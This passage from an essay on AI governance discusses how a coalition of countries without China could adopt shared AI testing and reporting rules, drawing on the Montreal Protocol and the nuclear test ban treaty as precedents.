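Amodei's second step is a coalition without China, similar to what he described in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interprets the June essay as a call for an alliance of democracies protected by export controls. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his September plan within two days, so agreement among the leading Western companies is at least conceivable.

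How much a coalition could do without China depends on the kind of agreement. Embedded evaluators, common tests and incident reports make the members safer even if China adopts none of them. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without a Chinese agreement, because slowing down would shrink its lead less than many people think. A long halt would be less effective without China, because Chinese developers could catch up within months.

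The Montreal Protocol shows how a coalition can grow. China was not among the countries that signed it in 1987. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join, but China and India objected to the cost. In 1990 the members set up a fund for developing countries. These countries also had ten extra years to phase out CFCs. China joined in 1991.

An AI coalition could copy some of this. Its members make most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and they could offer countries that join the agreement easier access to both. But Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so the coalition couldn't threaten to cut them off and would have to offer relief from existing controls instead. Ten extra years would be far too long in AI, but China could have a few months to reach a common ceiling before its own limit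 took effect.

The United States might be as hard to recruit as China. It has most of the frontier developers, and Trump has rejected global regulation outright. Without the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could still attach conditions to the chips and chipmaking machines they sell, but all four depend on American protection and would be reluctant to defy Washington.

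A coalition that included the United States could adopt testing and reporting rules immediately and agree to a limit on the pace of AI development that would take effect only once China also accepted it. The nuclear test ban treaty shows the risk of making such a condition too demanding. It required 44 named countries to ratify it before it could enter into force, and thirty years later it still isn't in force. A limit that needed only American and Chinese acceptance would be easier to trigger, and the United States would not have to slow down while it waited for China to decide.
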